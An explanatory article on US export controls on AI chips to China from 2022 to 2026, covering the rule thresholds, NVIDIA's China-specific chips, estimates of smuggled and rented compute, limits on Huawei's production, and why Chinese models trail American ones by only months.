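US export controls have almost certainly left China with fewer advanced chips than it would otherwise have bought. Yet the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only months. The effect of the controls is hard to measure, partly because the rules changed nearly every year and each version left a way around it.

### What did each rule measure?

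The rules rate a chip by its *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. The H100's is about 15,800.

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 GB/s. NVIDIA could therefore comply by slowing its chips' links without reducing their processing performance. It made the A800 and H800 for China with 400 GB/s links, and DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

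In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test and added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The density measure keeps a company from replacing one banned chip with several small, fast ones. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 stayed outside the rule only if its density was below 3.2, and one between 2,400 and 4,800 only if it was below 1.6. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and an 814 mm² die, giving a density of 2.9.

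The 2023 rule set no limit on memory, so NVIDIA gave the H20 a lot of it. The chip has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory at 4 TB/s, compared with the H100's 3.35 TB/s. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it can generate up to 57 tokens a second for a single user, while an H100 can generate up to 48. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought 1.5 million H20s. Together, those chips match 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth.

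In December 2024 the bureau restricted HBM sold on its own if its bandwidth exceeded 2 GB/s per square millimetre of the stack, as virtually all HBM then in production did. It also added about two dozen kinds of chipmaking equipment to the controls. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20.

| Date | What changed | What NVIDIA could sell in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | limits on speed and links together | A800, H800 |
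| October 2023 | limits on speed and density | H20 |
| December 2024 | limits on HBM and more factory equipment | H20 |
| April 2025 | licence needed for the H20 | nothing comparable |
| July 2025 | US allows the H20 again, then Beijing restricts it | few H20s |
| January 2026 | US considers licences for the H200 case by case | H200, if Beijing agrees |
| November 2026 | limits on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | H200 on paper, but NVIDIA stops shipping it |

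### Why did so few H200s reach China?

The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the 2022 limit. The January 2026 rule let the bureau approve chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. The H200 falls within those limits, but Blackwell does not. IFP notes that exporters had to certify that sales to China would not reduce supply for US customers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that NVIDIA sent the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff.

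Hardly any Nvidia H200 chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, says it preferred to build demand for Chinese chips. US paperwork was probably not the main reason, because Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

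Beijing relented slightly in August and let ByteDance and Tencent take some H200 chips. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

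NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip, including its share of the server, sold for $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips. In November the company said it was no longer shipping them.

The same week, the United States restricted the rental of computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, a Chinese company could legally use banned chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies access to a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. About 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips reach that limit, as do 86 of its Rubin chips, which fill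 little more than one rack.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

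### How many chips did China get anyway?

ChinaTalk added up every channel through the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

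A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's models seem to need, was also about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that it could be a coincidence.

Researchers have to estimate chip smuggling from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists indictments and press investigations that together allege almost 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents. The largest case involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI discounts the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling gets noticed, which gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

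A second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells, and gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and both methods depend on guesses about quantities nobody has observed.

Trade records can reveal signs of smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Large-scale smuggling would produce a gap like this, though companies could have misreported some shipments for other reasons.

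Rented capacity is the least certain part of China's compute supply. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a wide range because cloud companies don't publish the figure. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay over long distances. That objection seems weak, because the chips in an overseas data centre sit next to each other, and only the data and the finished model have to be sent over the long distance.

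Stockpiled parts add to these figures because they go into Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the new limits took effect. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million in December. Huawei also got about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, despite the controls.

Estimates of China's share of the world's computing differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the chips sold by leading designers, a share that has fallen over time. Another Epoch AI estimate, based on customs data, puts China's share since 2022 at about 10% and the United States' at 72%. ChinaTalk's estimate, which includes rented chips, is about 14%, still less than twice the computing OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

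### Why can't Chinese factories make up the difference?

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, so SMIC, China's largest chip maker, has to print its finest patterns with older machines that use 193 nm light instead of EUV's 13.5 nm. These machines can't print lines that close together in one exposure, so SMIC splits each pattern into several and prints them one after another. Every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC 3 nm process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

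A chip designer can make up for larger transistors with larger dies, but fewer of them come out without defects. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 mm² work. With the same density of defects, the share of good dies is:

good share = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)

An estimated 18% of the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, would be usable, compared with 35% of the roughly 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Both chips need two dies, so one wafer would yield about 7 of the 910C or 25 of the 950. This probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller, though doing so made the chip slower. One 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100, and one 950 as about half. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

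SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so the real numbers could be quite different from those in the example. If they matched, making the roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 43,000 wafers, a tenth of what the four leading US designers used in 2025. Getting that many wafers is hard but evidently possible.

Memory is harder to get. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only started to produce HBM in volume, and Huawei has had to design its 2026 products around whatever memory it could find:

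| Huawei chip | Memory | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory of the kind used in phones, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR is meant for prefill, where slow memory matters less. Only about a sixth of Huawei's chips will have Chinese HBM. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, gives a similar estimate of enough Chinese HBM for 250,000–300,000 910C-class chips.

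Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, while Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to ship the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of NVIDIA's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

The stockpile should run out in 2026, and output will then depend on CXMT and smugglers. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT started 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and it expects 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI multiplies two gaps to find what this means for Huawei if it uses only Chinese HBM:

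2026: 73 times less usable HBM × 2.7 times less computing per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei's output would therefore stay around 1% of NVIDIA's even as the memory shortage eases, because NVIDIA's chips will provide much more computing power per unit of memory. The figures are uncertain, but NVIDIA's output is more than 20 times Huawei's even at the extremes of the ranges. If Chinese memory production grows very fast, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what NVIDIA may make in 2028.

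Huawei looks stronger by memory bandwidth, at 3.2% of NVIDIA's in 2028, and it builds larger groups of closely linked chips. But its software is less mature than NVIDIA's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to NVIDIA. As of 2025, only two of the notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

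### Why are Chinese models only months behind?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, Epoch AI put the gap for open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

We can estimate how large a gap the chip shortage alone should cause. With training compute growing about fivefold a year and algorithms improving three- to tenfold, the leading developers' effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year. If the United States has seven times as much computing as China, and developers in both countries use it equally well, the lag should be:

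lag = ln 7 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 9 months, or ln 7 ÷ ln 50 ≈ 6 months

The cybersecurity gap fits this range, and the overall gap is smaller. The estimate is crude because it compares countries rather than developers, but it shows that a sevenfold shortage of chips is compatible with a lag of only a few months, because the frontier is moving so fast.

Chips are not the only influence on the gap. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though no export rule limits Amazon's supply of chips.

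Efficient methods explain some of the Chinese developers' success. In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen sees some merit in the argument that DeepSeek's efficiency shows the controls failed to restrain Chinese AI. But he rejects the claim that good AI doesn't need huge numbers of advanced chips. American developers can also adopt the methods that Chinese developers publish.

Leaks in the controls matter at least as much. Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's total and include most of China's best chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which NVIDIA can't sell to China, but it doesn't say what the signs are. It quotes a lawyer who says the training may have taken place in other countries.

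In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using distillation to copy American models on an "industrial" scale. Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, which saves chips because the company does not have to find those answers itself. For example, training a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on a million solved problems of 10,000 tokens each takes about 2.4×10^21 FLOP, or some 1,700 hours on one H100. Finding the solutions by trial and error could take far more computation.

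Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A model trained by distillation still needs a strong base model, which takes a large training run. If distillation were the main reason, Chinese models should do worst on skills that American companies keep their models from showing. The larger gap in cybersecurity is consistent with this, but it could have other explanations.

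Benchmark results also don't reflect the full shortage, because a developer can test a model on a few servers but needs many thousands of chips to serve millions of people. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, though weak demand and low prices may explain part of the gap. Open weights partly hide the shortage, because customers can run the models on chips the developer doesn't supply. Matsuoka finds that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, matches or beats leading closed models on long coding and agent tasks at about a sixth of the price, but that price is weak evidence of how many chips its developer has.

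Chinese developers have complained about limited access to chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could put huge amounts of computing into research while "we are stretched thin" just meeting customers' needs. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. Companies that want import licences have an incentive to complain, but the admission in a technical report is harder to dismiss than Liang's or Lin's remarks.

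### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics say the controls gave Chinese chip makers a protected market. Huawei's AI chip output will nearly double in 2026, from 800,000 to 1.5 million. Its AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion, at least 60% more than in 2025, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) also links the controls to faster Chinese chip production. The LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen suggests that China's chip-making effort extends beyond AI.

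IFP replies that controls on factory equipment keep Huawei from making enough chips to meet existing demand. If so, selling more NVIDIA chips to China would not reduce Huawei's sales this year. IFP also expects Beijing to create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States does, and Beijing's refusal of H200s supports this.

IFP's argument is strong for the short term. Over several years, a protected market still helps China's chip industry, because CXMT and SMIC can borrow and build more confidently when they know that buyers have few alternatives. Software may benefit most, because Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's programs, which Huawei can then fix. Few developers would use Ascend chips if NVIDIA chips were plentiful.

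Both readings can be true, since the controls may have widened the gap in capacity while speeding up the growth of China's chip industry, which might one day close it. So far the first effect is much larger. Huawei's extra 700,000 chips in 2026 are the less powerful kind, and NVIDIA ships as much computing power in about a week as those chips add in a year.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. Its first AI chip built this way should arrive in 2030. Chinese factories can still buy most of the equipment they need to bond two layers, but the controls cover some of the tools for stacking more.

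### What would China have without the controls?

NVIDIA has said that China used to bring in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies bought a fifth of its output in 2026, they would get the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. Huawei's production and the H200 sales together come to about 1 million. The loss is smaller than the difference, because smuggled and rented chips have made up part of it.

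Because chip supply was tight, most of the chips that China didn't get went to other buyers. Without the controls, American developers would have had fewer chips or paid more for them, so the controls may have widened the gap between the two countries by helping American developers as well as by limiting Chinese ones.

Without the controls, Chinese chip designers would also have had access to better factories. In 2022 the Chinese company Biren announced the BR100. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says it was allegedly the fastest chip on the market when it came out. TSMC was to make it, but reportedly stopped work for Biren after the October 2022 rule. ChinaTalk counts only about 12,000 Biren chips shipped. Biren might have struggled with software or sales even if TSMC had kept making its chips. Huawei is a less clear example, because earlier US restrictions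 had already cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

Without export controls, we would expect large NVIDIA clusters in China, much less smuggling, slower progress at CXMT and Huawei's software teams, and Chinese developers serving more users from their own data centres. It is harder to say whether their best models would be better. By the lag formula, doubling China's computing would advance its developers by only two to three months, though that is about as large as their whole measured gap.

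The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because no one can observe how China would have done without them. Beijing was funding its chip industry long before 2022, and since mid-2025 it has turned away many chips that Washington would have allowed. The controls also take effect slowly. Companies trained models on H800s they had bought legally in 2023 a year earlier, and chipmakers are still putting HBM from the 2024 stockpile into new chips.

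The limits on rented computing may be a better test, because they took effect on a known date and apply to the largest channel in ChinaTalk's estimate. If Chinese developers lose most of that capacity in 2027 and their models fall further behind, rented chips probably mattered a lot. The test will work only if the bureau refuses most licences and the same chips don't reach China by another route.
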